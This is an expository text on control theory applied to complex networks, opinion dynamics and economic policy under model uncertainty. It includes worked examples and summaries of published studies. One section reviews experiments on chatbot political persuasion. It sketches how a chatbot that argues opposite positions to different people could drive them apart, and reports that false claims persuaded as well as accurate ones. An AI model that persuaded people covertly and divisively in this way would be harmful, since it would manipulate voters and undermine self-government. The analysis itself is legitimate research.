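As with living cells, it may be feasible to move a large nonlinear network from a bad stable state to a good one even if full control is not feasible. Each stable state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the system reaches that state without intervention. In the tax model, the basin of +1 is every positive value of x.

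In *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013) look for a single change to the present state that moves the system into the desired basin of attraction. They allow for practical limits, such as when a manager may be able to reduce the numbers of some species but not increase them. A suitable change exists exactly when the states that permitted changes can reach overlap with the basin.

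In a large network, finding the whole basin would take far too long, so their method builds up the change step by step:

1. Simulate the system from its present state and find when it comes closest to the target.
2. Linearise along that path to calculate how a small change now would affect the state at that time.
3. Make the small permitted change that brings the path closest to the target, and repeat from the new starting point.

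Linear approximations remain useful here because the method recalculates them after every step. The method always found a solution in random test networks where one was known to exist. Cornelius and colleagues also applied it to a 60-node model of a blood cancer, in which the cancerous and normal conditions are different stable states. It rescued 67% of 10,000 starting states that would have led to cancer by changing up to 31 nodes once. Changing an average of 3.4 nodes was enough for those states.

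The necessary changes can seem counterproductive. An earlier version, *Controlling Complex Networks with Compensatory Perturbations* (2011), describes cases where the best intervention suppresses nodes that are already below their target levels. Such a policy would be hard to defend to voters, especially if it depended on a model they had no reason to trust.

In some networks, holding one node at a high level is enough to revive the network. In *Reviving networked multi-dimensional dynamical systems*, Dong, Zeng and Li (2025) group the other nodes by their distance from the controlled one. This makes the system small enough that they can calculate how much control it needs.

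All these calculations need equations for the network. *Networks in Motion* (2012) suggests that such methods could eventually help control financial crises but warns of "a big leap" from theory to practice. Without reliable equations for a society, the method cannot locate the edge of a better basin. It offers only the qualitative lesson that a modest, temporary intervention may have lasting effects if the society is already close to that edge.

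### When the linear drivers are the wrong ones

The driver nodes of a linear model may be poor choices for such a rescue. Jiang and Lai (2019) tested this in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, using 43 real networks of plants and their insect pollinators. In their nonlinear model, plants and insects collapse together when the benefit they give each other becomes too weak. Improving conditions does not bring them back unless somebody keeps one insect species at a fixed level.

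They ranked each insect species by how early its support allowed the whole network to recover. They then treated the network as linear and ranked the species by how often each appeared in the smallest possible sets of drivers. In most networks, the two rankings were negatively correlated. Species with many connections were usually best for recovery, whereas the linear method favoured those with few. The one network where the rankings agreed well had only six insect species, four of which were in every smallest set.

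In a network of yeast genes, the linear method ranked four genes among the highest even though they could not restore the network at all. Each appeared in more than 80% of the smallest driver sets.

Jiang and Lai also found that one of the pollinator networks had about a trillion different driver sets of the smallest size. A published list of a company's or country's "driver nodes" may therefore be one arbitrary choice among many.

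The title of their paper claims more than these results show. The linear ranking is about steering every node to any value, while the nonlinear one is about recovering from a collapse, so we should expect some disagreement. They acknowledge that recovery is a special kind of control and that they know of no general method for comparing the two. But recovery is often what a society needs. A finance ministry that used linear driver counts to decide which banks to support in a crisis could choose small, poorly connected ones whose rescue would not help the rest.

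*Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) argues that when nodes are nonlinear, driver-node results generally do not provide a rule for setting the inputs.

### Learning the equations from data

If nobody knows the equations, researchers can try to estimate them from records of the system's behaviour. One popular approach adds variables until a nonlinear system becomes linear. Take:

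```
dx1/dt = -x1
dx2/dt = -x2 + x1²
```

The system dx1/dt = -x1, dx2/dt = -x2 + x1² is not linear, but adding a third variable, x3 = x1², makes it exactly linear, because then dx2/dt = -x2 + x3 and dx3/dt = -2 x3. The Koopman operator generalizes this idea. Most systems would need infinitely many extra variables, so in practice a program learns a finite set that fits the data approximately.

*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) uses such models to estimate which states a system can reach. The exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible to compute, so the method computes a set meant to be large enough to contain all of them. Such a set can rule out goals that lie outside it, but it can't confirm that a goal inside it is reachable.

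*Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (2026) points out that an earlier method's guarantees applied only to the learned model, not to the real system. Ding and Deka (2025), in *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty*, account for the error from limited data, but their guarantee that the system reaches its target within a certain period holds only with a stated probability.

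Other methods assume a particular form for the equations. *Data-Driven Global Stabilization of Unknown Infinite Networks* (2026) designs stabilising rules from one noisy record per subsystem, but the dynamics must be polynomial, that is, sums of products of the variables. An on-off rule, such as a benefit that stops at a certain income, is not polynomial.

In *From Inference to Control*, Delabays, Chen and colleagues (2025) infer which nodes interact in groups, then choose where to intervene. They can guarantee structural controllability only for certain polynomial systems and rely on a rule of thumb for others. In one simulation with ten nodes, the method found only 25% to 55% of the real three-way interactions and reported some two-way links that did not exist. A simple control rule based on these faulty results still kept the system near its equilibrium. A government might likewise stabilise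 an economy using a poor model, but this would not show that the model was accurate for larger changes.

Stable systems are especially hard to learn about because they spend most of their time near one state. Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, cite a result that a single record can identify a system's equations uniquely only if the system is chaotic and so passes through many different states. Their method looks for equations that are useful for control, even if they aren't the true ones. It can learn systems with several stable states, including one with tipping points at ±0.385 like those in the tax model. But researchers can't rerun a country's history with different settings, as engineers can with a chemical reactor.

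Suppose a tax office has years of data in which compliance stayed between -1.05 and -0.95. At -0.95 without enforcement, the nonlinear model predicts that compliance falls at a rate of 0.093 a year, while the linear approximation predicts 0.1. Ordinary errors in the data would hide this difference, yet only the nonlinear model has a second stable state, in which nearly everyone pays. To find out which model is right, the office would have to try much stronger enforcement or study other countries, where people may respond differently.

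## Steering opinions through leaders and stubborn agents

The tax model described compliance with a single number, while opinion models track each person's opinion separately. The people are the system, their opinions are the state, and the input comes from whoever influences others without being influenced in return. This may be a party leader, an advertiser, a newspaper or a chatbot.

### How a leader becomes an input

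In the 1950s the social psychologist John French proposed that people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions they hear. The statistician Morris DeGroot later allowed any set of weights:

```
x(t+1) = W x(t)
```

Each row of W holds the weights one person gives to everyone's opinions, including their own, and sums to 1. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) gives the example of three people in a line who give equal weight to themselves and their neighbours. They end up agreeing on a weighted average of their starting opinions, in which the middle person's opinion has a weight of 3/7 and the other two have 2/7 each. French called a person's weight in the final opinion their social power.

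This system has no inputs, so the starting opinions decide the outcome. Now suppose one person, the leader, ignores everyone else. The leader's opinion no longer depends on the state, so it becomes the input u, and the weights that the others give the leader become a column b of the matrix B:

```
x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)
```

The matrix A now contains only the weights among the followers. A second leader adds a second column to the input matrix. Proskurnikov and Tempo describe a continuous-time version by Taylor, in which mass media influence opinions through a matrix of "persuasibility constants".

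### Followers who always move together

Suppose two followers do not listen to each other, and each gives a weight of 0.5 to the leader and 0.5 to their own previous opinion. Then b = (0.5, 0.5) and Ab = (0.25, 0.25), so the controllability matrix K has rank 1. The gap between the followers' opinions halves in every round, whatever the leader tells them, so if they start with the same opinion, they always agree.

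If the second follower gives the leader a weight of only 0.3, the columns are (0.5, 0.3) and (0.25, 0.21). The rank is now 2 because the two followers respond at different speeds, and the leader can use that difference.

Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) proved in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* that, when links run equally in both directions, a leader cannot control a network if some followers could swap places without changing the links among the followers or to the leader. A single leader therefore can never control a ring, although it can control a line from one end.

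Rahmani and colleagues found that a leader linked equally to every member of a network could not control it, even though the network had no symmetry. The averaging model shows why. If everyone gives the leader the same weight w, every entry of b is w. The weights that each follower gives to the followers add up to 1 - w, so Ab = (1 - w)b. Every column of K is then a multiple of b, so K has rank 1 regardless of who listens to whom among the followers. A broadcaster whom everyone trusts equally therefore shifts everyone's opinion by the same amount and cannot influence the differences between them.

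Closed communities are another obstacle. Doostmohammadian and Khan show that if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion and the strengths of influence can vary independently, structural controllability requires an input to every tightly linked group that listens to nobody outside it. One well-placed input per group is enough. A religious community that ignores national media would therefore need a leader of its own.

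### Limited messages and lasting agreement

Suppose opinions run from -1, strongly against a policy, to 1, strongly in favour. In the example with rank 2, both followers start at 0, and the leader wants the first at 1 and the second at -1 after two rounds. The leader would have to send a message of -26.7 and then one of 15.3, but no real opinion is that extreme. Rahmani and colleagues note that their results also assume no limit on the size of messages.

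With messages between -1 and 1, the widest gap the leader can open between two followers who start in agreement is 0.48, although the scale allows a gap of 2. This requires both followers to start at -1 and the leader to argue for 1 twice, which moves the first follower to 0.5 and the second to 0.02. If the leader keeps arguing for 1 after that, the gap shrinks.

A single leader with a constant message u can hold the followers in agreement with that message, but in no other pattern of opinions. Each follower's weights add up to 1, so the holding condition x = Ax + bu has only one solution, in which everyone holds the opinion u. Rahmani and colleagues prove the same for their networks.

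Two leaders who disagree can keep opinions spread out. A person who gives equal weight to their own opinion and to each leader's ends up halfway between the two leaders. But if the leaders' opinions stay at 0.2 and 0.6 and everyone listens to them, directly or through others, nobody can remain at 0.9.

### People who keep part of their own opinion

Lasting disagreement is common in real societies, and in the 1960s the psychologist Robert Abelson asked what a model would have to assume to produce it. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's answer was that people partly hold on to an original opinion, which the literature calls a prejudice:

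```
x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I - S) p
```

Here p is the list of prejudices, and S is a diagonal matrix of susceptibilities. A susceptibility of 1 gives DeGroot's model, and 0 describes a fully stubborn person. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses one minus this number as its measure of stubbornness. The opinions settle at:

```
x = (I - S W)^(-1) (I - S) p
```

This formula holds if everyone either has some attachment to a prejudice or listens, directly or through others, to somebody who does. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls people who do neither "oblivious", and they follow DeGroot's model among themselves.

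Proskurnikov and Tempo apply the model to four people whose opinions start at -1, -0.2, 0.6 and 1. The third person never changes opinion. If the other three have no attachment to their original opinions, all four end at 0.6. If the three instead give their original opinions weights of 22%, 21.5% and 28.6%, they end at about 0.17, 0.35 and 0.67.

In this second case, the formula implies that if the third person changed their own opinion by 1, the others' final opinions would change by about 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53. The third person could move the group about half as far as in DeGroot's model, and could hardly change the differences among the other three.

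Using the formula requires knowing W, S and p, but elections and many polls record only a yes or no. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check whether given prejudices and levels of stubbornness could have produced such a record, within a small error. Other values may also fit the same record.

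### Messages that are too far away

In all these models, a more extreme message has a larger effect. This does not always hold in the Hegselmann-Krause model, where each person averages only the opinions within a certain range of their own (Mirtabatabaei and Bullo, *On Opinion Dynamics in Heterogeneous Networks*). Models with this limit are called bounded-confidence models.

Suppose two people are at 0 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, a leader stays at 40, and each person hears only opinions within 22 points of their own. The person at 0 hears only the one at 20 and moves to 10. The person at 20 hears both the other person and the leader, and stays at 20. In the next two rounds they move to 15 and 23.3, then to 19.2 and 26.1. The first person is now also close enough to hear the leader, and both eventually reach 40.

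If the leader instead counts as eight voices, perhaps by owning eight newspapers, the person at 20 moves to 34 in the first round, while the other again moves to 10. They are then 24 apart and no longer hear each other, so the second person stays at 10 forever. The stronger leader thus loses a follower whom the weaker one kept. The stronger leader could have won both people by staying at 20 until they came close and only then moving to 40.

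When a message is out of a follower's range, that follower's entry in b is zero. The rank of K therefore depends on people's current opinions, as it can depend on the state in other nonlinear systems.

Some models also assume that people move away from opinions far from their own. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* tested this in two experiments, one on 31 issues and the other on 20, and found that neither disagreement nor dislike drove opinions further apart.

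### Where to place a stubborn agent

A campaign can rarely speak to everyone, so it must choose whom to recruit. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (2024) describes research on choosing a limited number of people whose opinions then stay fixed while everyone else's adjust. The best choice depends on which other people are stubborn, meaning that their opinions also stay fixed.

Suppose five people in a line each give equal weight to themselves and their neighbours, and the first is a stubborn opponent at 0. A campaign can make one of the others a stubborn supporter at 1:

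| Supporter's place | Final opinions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 |

The best place for the supporter is next to the opponent, where it cuts the opponent off from everyone else. Without an opponent, a supporter in any position would eventually bring everyone's opinion to 1, and the position would affect only how long that takes. A list of a country's most influential people is therefore of little use without a list of those already working for the other side.

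### Evidence from small groups

*Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's point that the Friedkin-Johnsen model is the only one of its kind that researchers have tested in a sustained series of experiments on people. These experiments involved small and medium-sized groups, so they provide little evidence about a country of millions.

*Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) followed 30 groups that each discussed 15 issues in sequence. The influence people had on earlier issues affected who influenced whom on the next one. The weights in W, and therefore A and b, change from one issue to the next, so a test that uses weights from an earlier issue may give the wrong answer. UC Santa Barbara reports a related study by Friedkin and Bullo in which groups could agree on either a true or a false answer, depending on their pattern of influence.

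Other experiments support the general idea of averaging but don't test this model. In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, majorities and minorities in 16 groups tended to move towards each other, and the minorities generally moved further. Averaging would produce this, because minority members hear more opposing opinions than majority members do.

Group pressure can also have a large immediate effect. *The power of social influence* describes an older experiment in which Crutchfield asked people whether they agreed that a society may suspend free speech whenever it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of the 50 who answered under group pressure. The samples were small, and people may have changed their answers without changing their minds.

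Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* notes that researchers have seldom used experimental data even to test such models, partly because real interactions are hard to reproduce under controlled conditions. For large societies, the models are better for qualitative guidance than for calculating anyone's final opinion.

### How strong an input is a chatbot?

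Experiments with language models measure the strength of one input directly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

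People who disagreed at the start moved further, by 15.2 points on average. This is hard to reconcile with a narrow range of confidence, although they also had more room to move. But the participants were paid to take part, whereas in daily life people can avoid distant opinions by not starting the conversation.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage came mainly from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

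Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These figures do not fit a single rate of decay. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 14% of the AI effect remained. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough. One explanation, in terms of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, is that people mostly return to their original opinion, but the conversation shifts that opinion slightly.

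Repetition could make up for the fading. If each conversation adds 9.4 points, 40% of any effect survives each month, and effects add up, monthly conversations would eventually keep an opinion between about 6 and 16 points above its starting level. The experiments did not test this, and people may tire of the topic or stop listening.

The number of people reached is a tighter limit. If one voter in twenty had a single conversation that shifted their opinion by 12.9 points, the electorate's average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later, not counting any influence on friends. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that exposure usually varies much more than persuasiveness, and that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

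Chatbots, however, remove the symmetry that limits a broadcaster. A program can argue for a policy with one person and against it with their neighbour, so each person receives a separate input. In the example of two followers who each give the leader a weight of 0.5, B becomes a diagonal matrix with rank 2. Constant messages of 1 and -1 would hold the two at opposite ends of the scale, which a single broadcast could not do. If the followers also listened to each other, they would end up closer together, and they might notice that they had heard opposite arguments.

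The program would need only a list of which position to argue with whom. It would need little other information about either person, since tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments.

### When opinions stop being an independent input

When the electorate is the steering party, its votes are the inputs. This assumes that the votes come from outside the system. Suppose instead that the legislature follows average opinion v, and that a broadcaster with message m has weight w in that opinion:

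```
v(t+1) = (1 - w) v(t) + w m(t)
u(t)   = v(t)
```

Opinion is now added to the three-variable model as a fourth state variable, and the broadcaster's message is the input. With c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, the legislature's decision can steer the original three variables, so the broadcaster can steer all four for any w above zero. The broadcaster can do this even though elections still take place and the legislature still obeys the public.

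The size of w does not change the rank, just as the size of b did not. The Friedkin-Johnsen model measures how much of the outcome still comes from the public. In the four-person example, about 55% of the other three's final opinions comes from the person who never yields and 45% from their own prejudices. An outside source with a 10% share in one country and a 90% share in another could pass the same rank test in both, but the first public would govern itself much more.

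This share depends on treating prejudices as people's own, although they also came from parents, schools and earlier news. No electorate forms its opinions without influence, and persuasion is a normal part of democracy. Removing all deliberate influence would not guarantee majority rule. In the model of *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in Opinion Dynamics*, ordinary discussion alone can turn an initial minority into the majority.

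Whether a source of influence is part of the system's state or an input depends mainly on whether it has to respond to the public. A party that changes its message after losing votes is part of the state because the public influences it in turn, while a source that can ignore the public is an input. The same chatbot could be either, depending on whether its owner is accountable to its users.

In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that if audiences cannot screen out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend mainly on those who build and deploy it. Even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies supplying them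 could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

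## Choosing policy when the model may be wrong

The separation principle applies only when policymakers know the model's coefficients. In practice they have only estimates, and the best policy for the estimated model may do badly in the real economy.

### A smaller dose of an uncertain instrument

Suppose a government wants to raise output by 1, and each unit of stimulus u raises it by β. If β is certainly 1, the right dose is 1. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied how the best policy changes when the effect itself is uncertain. Let β have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected squared miss is then:

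```
expected loss = (u - 1)² + 0.25 u²
```

The first term comes from the average miss. The second comes from the uncertainty the policy adds, which grows with the dose. The loss is lowest at u = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, where it is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for the full dose and 1 for doing nothing. Output will fall 0.2 short of the goal on average, but the result is more predictable than with the full dose.

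A shock unrelated to the policy, such as a bad harvest, adds the same amount to the loss whatever the dose, so doubt about such shocks does not change the best policy. Barlevy notes in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that Brainard was careful to limit the result to certain kinds of doubt, although others sometimes cite it as a general rule.

Uncertainty about how long a deviation will last can even justify a stronger response. Suppose inflation will be 0.7 points above target next year unless the central bank acts, and a share a of any remaining deviation will carry over to the year after. The bank wants to minimise the sum of the squared deviations in both years and the square of the number of points by which it lowers next year's inflation. If a is certain to be 0.7, the bank should lower next year's inflation by 0.42 points. If a has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the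 reduction should be 0.44 points, because a smaller deviation next year makes inflation the year after less uncertain. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) lists three studies that found stronger responses of this kind, including one by Ulf Söderström (2002) on uncertainty about the persistence of inflation.

A government that is unsure how well its instruments work also has reason to use more of them than Tinbergen's rule requires. Suppose a second instrument has the same average effect on output and the same standard deviation as the first, with independent errors. The best policy uses 0.44 units of each, and the expected loss falls from 0.2 to 0.11, because one instrument may work better than expected when the other works worse. A second instrument helps even if it is less reliable. If its standard deviation is 1, the best policy uses 0.67 units of the first and 0.17 of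 the second, with an expected loss of 0.17.

The benefit disappears if both instruments always have the same error. This could happen with two kinds of cash payment whose effects both depend on how much of an extra pound households spend.

### Guarding against the worst case

Brainard's method requires probabilities for the possible values of β. A government may have no basis for estimating these, especially when there are few precedents. Worst-case design, also called minimax, requires only a range of values and selects the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.

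Let y be the gap between inflation and its target, with y(t+1) = a y(t) + u(t). The best guess for a is 0.7, but it could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.1.

| Rule | Next gap if a = 0.5 | If a = 0.7 | If a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = -0.7y | -0.2y | 0 | 0.4y |
| u = -0.8y | -0.3y | -0.1y | 0.3y |

The worst-case rule is u = -0.8y, which cuts the largest miss from 0.4|y| to 0.3|y|. It is stronger than the best-guess rule because the range extends further above 0.7 than below it. But it misses by 0.1|y| if the best guess is right.

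Suppose β in the stimulus example could lie anywhere from -0.2 to 1.2. The policy with the smallest worst-case miss is to do nothing, which leaves a miss of 1. Either a positive or a negative dose could lower output and make the miss larger than 1. The system is controllable for every value of β except zero, but positive and negative values require doses of opposite sign. Controllability is therefore not robust when the sign of the effect is in doubt.

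In the three-variable model, the estimate of c, the effect of household allocations on automated investment, was 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. The range within two standard errors, from -0.04 to 0.08, includes zero, so a legislature that planned for the worst case would not use household allocations to steer the automated sector.

Economists have had similar trouble with interest rates. Higher rates should lower inflation, but statistical models often found that inflation rose after a rate increase, a result known as the price puzzle. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, connect the puzzle to reverse causality. Central banks raise rates when inflation is high, so the data mix the effect of rates on inflation with the effect of inflation on rates.

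A mistake about the sign of a policy's effect can be very damaging. Suppose 90% of excess inflation persists into the next year, and each extra point on the interest rate lowers next year's inflation by 0.5 points. A central bank that raises its rate by 0.8 points for every point of excess inflation reduces the share that persists to 50%. If the bank wrongly believes that each extra point raises inflation by 0.5 points, it will use the same calculation and cut the rate by 0.8 points instead. Excess inflation then grows by 30% every year.

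Barlevy points out that worst-case policies can also change abruptly. If the lower limit of β in the stimulus example rises from -0.2 to 0.01, the worst-case dose jumps from 0 to 1.65, even though the larger dose reduces the largest possible miss only from 1 to 0.98. If β turns out to be 1, that dose makes output overshoot by 0.65.

Doing nothing is a reasonable precaution only if the problem is not growing. If it is growing, the government could make a small policy change and see whether output rises or falls. A one-off worst-case calculation leaves out this option.

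### A game against nature

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted robust control, a more general form of worst-case design, from engineering. In their approach, the policymaker has a benchmark model but suspects that it is wrong in some unknown way. To find a policy that would still work, the policymaker imagines an opponent who distorts the model to cause as much damage as possible. A penalty on distortions keeps the opponent from choosing absurd models.

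Here is a one-period version:

```
y(t+1) = 0.7 y(t) + u(t) + w(t)
loss   = y(t+1)² + u(t)² - θ w(t)²
```

The policymaker chooses u to keep the loss low, knowing that nature will then choose the distortion w to raise it. The term u² is the loss from using the instrument. The penalty parameter θ is high when the policymaker trusts the model.

| θ | Best policy | Persistence in nature's worst case |
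|---|---|---|
| Infinite | -0.35y | 0.70 |
| 5 | -0.39y | 0.78 |
| 2 | -0.47y | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | -0.53y | 1.05 |

Each policy is also the best choice for someone certain that persistence has the value in the last column. A policymaker with θ = 2 thinks persistence is probably 0.7 but acts as if it were 0.93. If θ is below 1, the penalty is too small for any policy to keep the loss finite.

Hansen and Sargent choose θ using detection-error probabilities, which measure how often a statistician would be wrong about whether the benchmark or the worst-case model produced a given record. If the statistician would almost never be wrong, the worst case is too far-fetched and θ should be higher. In the example with θ = 2, the policy reduces persistence to 0.23 under the benchmark and 0.47 under the worst case. The statistician would pick the wrong model about one time in five with a record of 40 periods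 and about one time in ten with 100 periods, so a policymaker with either record could still reasonably worry about the worst case.

Worst-case planning may also explain some poor forecasts. The economists Christina and David Romer criticised the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Ellison and Sargent (2009) replied that the committee was describing a worst case to help it design robust decisions, so it was inappropriate to compare the accuracy of its forecasts with that of others. Without independent evidence of what the committee feared, this defence could excuse many kinds of forecasting error.

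### Stronger or weaker responses

Early applications to monetary policy mostly favored stronger responses than the benchmark model implied. Marc Giannoni found this in a forward-looking model, where people act on the policy they expect in future. In *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, Onatski and Stock used a two-equation model of the US economy by Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson and found that robust policies were more aggressive in most cases, but not all.

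Comparing many complete models can lead to the opposite advice. Dück and Verona (2023), in *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, looked for interest-rate rules that work well across 9 models of the euro area and 29 of the United States. They concluded that central banks should respond less strongly to inflation when they are unsure which model is right.

For example, suppose inflation persists fully from year to year, and a rule sets the interest rate to reduce the gap between inflation and its target by a fraction f each year. If the interest rate has twice the expected effect, the rule changes inflation by 2f times the gap. With f = 1, the rule closes the gap in one year if the effect is as expected, but if the effect is twice as strong, a gap of 1 becomes -1, then 1 again, and so on forever. With f = 2/3, the gap shrinks by two thirds each year in both cases, although inflation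 overshoots the target in the second.

Barlevy concludes that robust policy is neither always cautious nor always aggressive. A worst-case rule responds less when the main danger is that the instrument is stronger than expected, and more when the main danger is that the instrument is weak or that deviations persist.

Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, compared four models used at the European Central Bank and found that fully insuring against the worst-case model only moderately worsened expected performance. But the probabilities that would justify this policy strongly favoured one of the four models, so the choice of which models to include matters a great deal.

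### Objections to worst-case reasoning

Sims objects in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that worst-case reasoning can violate the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a central bank that would raise its interest rate if oil prices rose, and would also raise it if they did not, should raise it without waiting to find out. People who apply worst-case reasoning separately to each decision can even accept a series of bets that together are certain to lose money.

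Sims also objects that the studies examined minor doubts and ignored major ones. They varied the coefficients of a model but left out the lower limit on interest rates, the role of government budgets in setting prices, and the possibility that increases in output are desirable. The lower limit soon mattered, because the Federal Reserve's rate was close to zero from late 2008 to 2015. Sims still considers worst-case calculations useful for exposing assumptions, as long as they don't replace a full assessment of uncertainty.

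Barlevy replies that assigning probabilities is not obviously better when nobody knows them. In experiments, many people prefer a lottery with known odds to one with unknown odds, and no single set of probabilities can explain their choices. Barlevy does not take this as proof that governments should plan for the worst, and treats the choice between assigning probabilities and planning for the worst as partly a matter of preference.

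The choice of range is harder to defend. Barlevy compares policymakers to a hiker who is one mile from a straight road but has forgotten in which direction. Walking a mile out and then following a circle around the starting point could take 7.28 miles, while the route with the shortest worst-case distance takes at most 6.40. The hiker knows all the road's possible positions, since it must touch that circle somewhere, but an economist has to decide which models to include and may leave out one that the data can hardly distinguish from a model that was included.

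### Damping some swings amplifies others

Any record of inflation or output can be split into regular swings of different lengths. Even with a correct model, a policy that reduces some of these swings makes others larger. In *Elements of a Theory of Design Limits to Optimal Policy*, Brock and Durlauf (2004) use the Bode integral constraint, a result from engineering, to show that a feedback rule cannot reduce all of them at once.

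Take y(t+1) = 0.7 y(t) + u(t) plus a random shock, with the rule u = -0.7y. The rule removes everything that would carry over from one year to the next, and cuts the overall variance by about half. Its effect depends on the length of the swing:

| Length of swing | Size with the rule, relative to no policy |
|---|---|
| Very long | 0.30 |
| 10 years | 0.60 |
| 5.2 years | 1.00 |
| 4 years | 1.22 |
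| 2 years | 1.70 |

To see why short swings grow under the rule, suppose the shocks alternate between 1 and -1. Without policy, what remains of last year's shock partly cancels this year's, and y settles into swings between 0.59 and -0.59. The rule removes that remainder, so y swings between 1 and -1. If the shock is 1 every year, the effects accumulate and y settles at 3.33 without policy, while the rule holds it at 1.

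Under the Bode constraint, the average logarithm of these multipliers, taken evenly over all frequencies, cannot be below zero. In the example it is exactly zero. If the economy would move away from equilibrium on its own, the average must be above zero, so reducing some swings by a given amount requires amplifying others more than it would if the economy were stable.

The total variance can still fall, because most economic variables have large slow swings and small fast ones. The trade-off matters when people care more about some swings than others. A rule that smooths output over a decade may produce larger changes from year to year, which could be worse for workers with little savings. *Design limits and dynamic policy analysis* (Brock, Durlauf and Rondina, 2013) extends the theory of such limits for the study of macroeconomic policy.

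In a euro-area model studied by Dück and Verona, a rule designed to reduce inflation swings lasting two to eight years also reduced shorter swings but made longer ones larger. Across their models, central banks that want to reduce only swings of certain lengths should respond less to inflation than those that want to reduce total variance.

*No free lunch* (Thistle and Miller, 2016) identifies a related limit on when benefits can arrive. In some models, a variable's future values, discounted so that later years count less, must sum to zero whatever the policy. Suppose one unit of a labour-market reform lowers employment by 1 in the following year and raises it by 2 the year after, with no later effect. If each year counts half as much as the one before, the loss and the gain cancel. They also cancel for any series of reforms and reversals that eventually ends.

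A government could reverse one unit of the reform to raise employment by 1 immediately, but employment would be 2 lower the year after. To prevent this, it would have to reverse at least two more units, then four, then eight. The system passes Kalman's test, yet no sustainable policy can bring the gain forward without a later loss. Thistle and Miller suggest the same mechanism may explain the price puzzle, in which case inflation could actually rise before it falls.

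### The rise and decline of control methods in macroeconomics

Engineers brought feedback control into economics soon after the Second World War. Chatelain and Ralf recount that in 1949 Phillips built a hydraulic computer, the MONIAC, in which water flowing through connected tubes represented national income. In the 1960s economists began calculating optimal policies, and in 1972 about 40 economists met 20 engineers at Princeton to discuss control under uncertainty. The Federal Reserve's model at the time had hundreds of equations.

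Confidence in frequent intervention then weakened. In *The Debate on Fine-Tuning* (1975), Budd counted five major budget packages in Britain in the two years from spring 1973. Critics argued that the economy would return to equilibrium by itself and that policy was making it less stable. Budd answered that intervention could still speed up the return, but that the case for it would be much weaker if firms and households were as well informed as the government.

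Two academic arguments further weakened the case for applying control theory to policy. Lucas objected that people change their behaviour when policy changes. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government's best plan may stop being the best once people have acted on it. For example, a government might promise not to tax new factories so that firms build them, but once the factories exist, it has a reason to tax them. Firms that foresee this will not build. Engineers do not face this problem because machines do not respond to expected changes in their controls.

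Chatelain and Ralf argue that economists overstated both arguments. Separating the effect of interest rates on inflation from the bank's response to inflation is difficult but possible in principle. Control methods can also handle broken promises if the government can commit to its original plan. In their view, opponents of active policy used control theory to model households and firms while rejecting it for governments.

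Their history explains part of the decline, but active policy had also disappointed people. Inflation was high in the 1970s, and the output gap estimates that policymakers relied on were badly wrong.

The decline delayed work on uncertain models. In 1978 the engineer John Doyle showed that a Kalman filter combined with the best rule for a known model can become unstable if that model is slightly wrong. Engineers responded by developing robust control, which took more than fifteen years to reach macroeconomics, according to Chatelain and Ralf.

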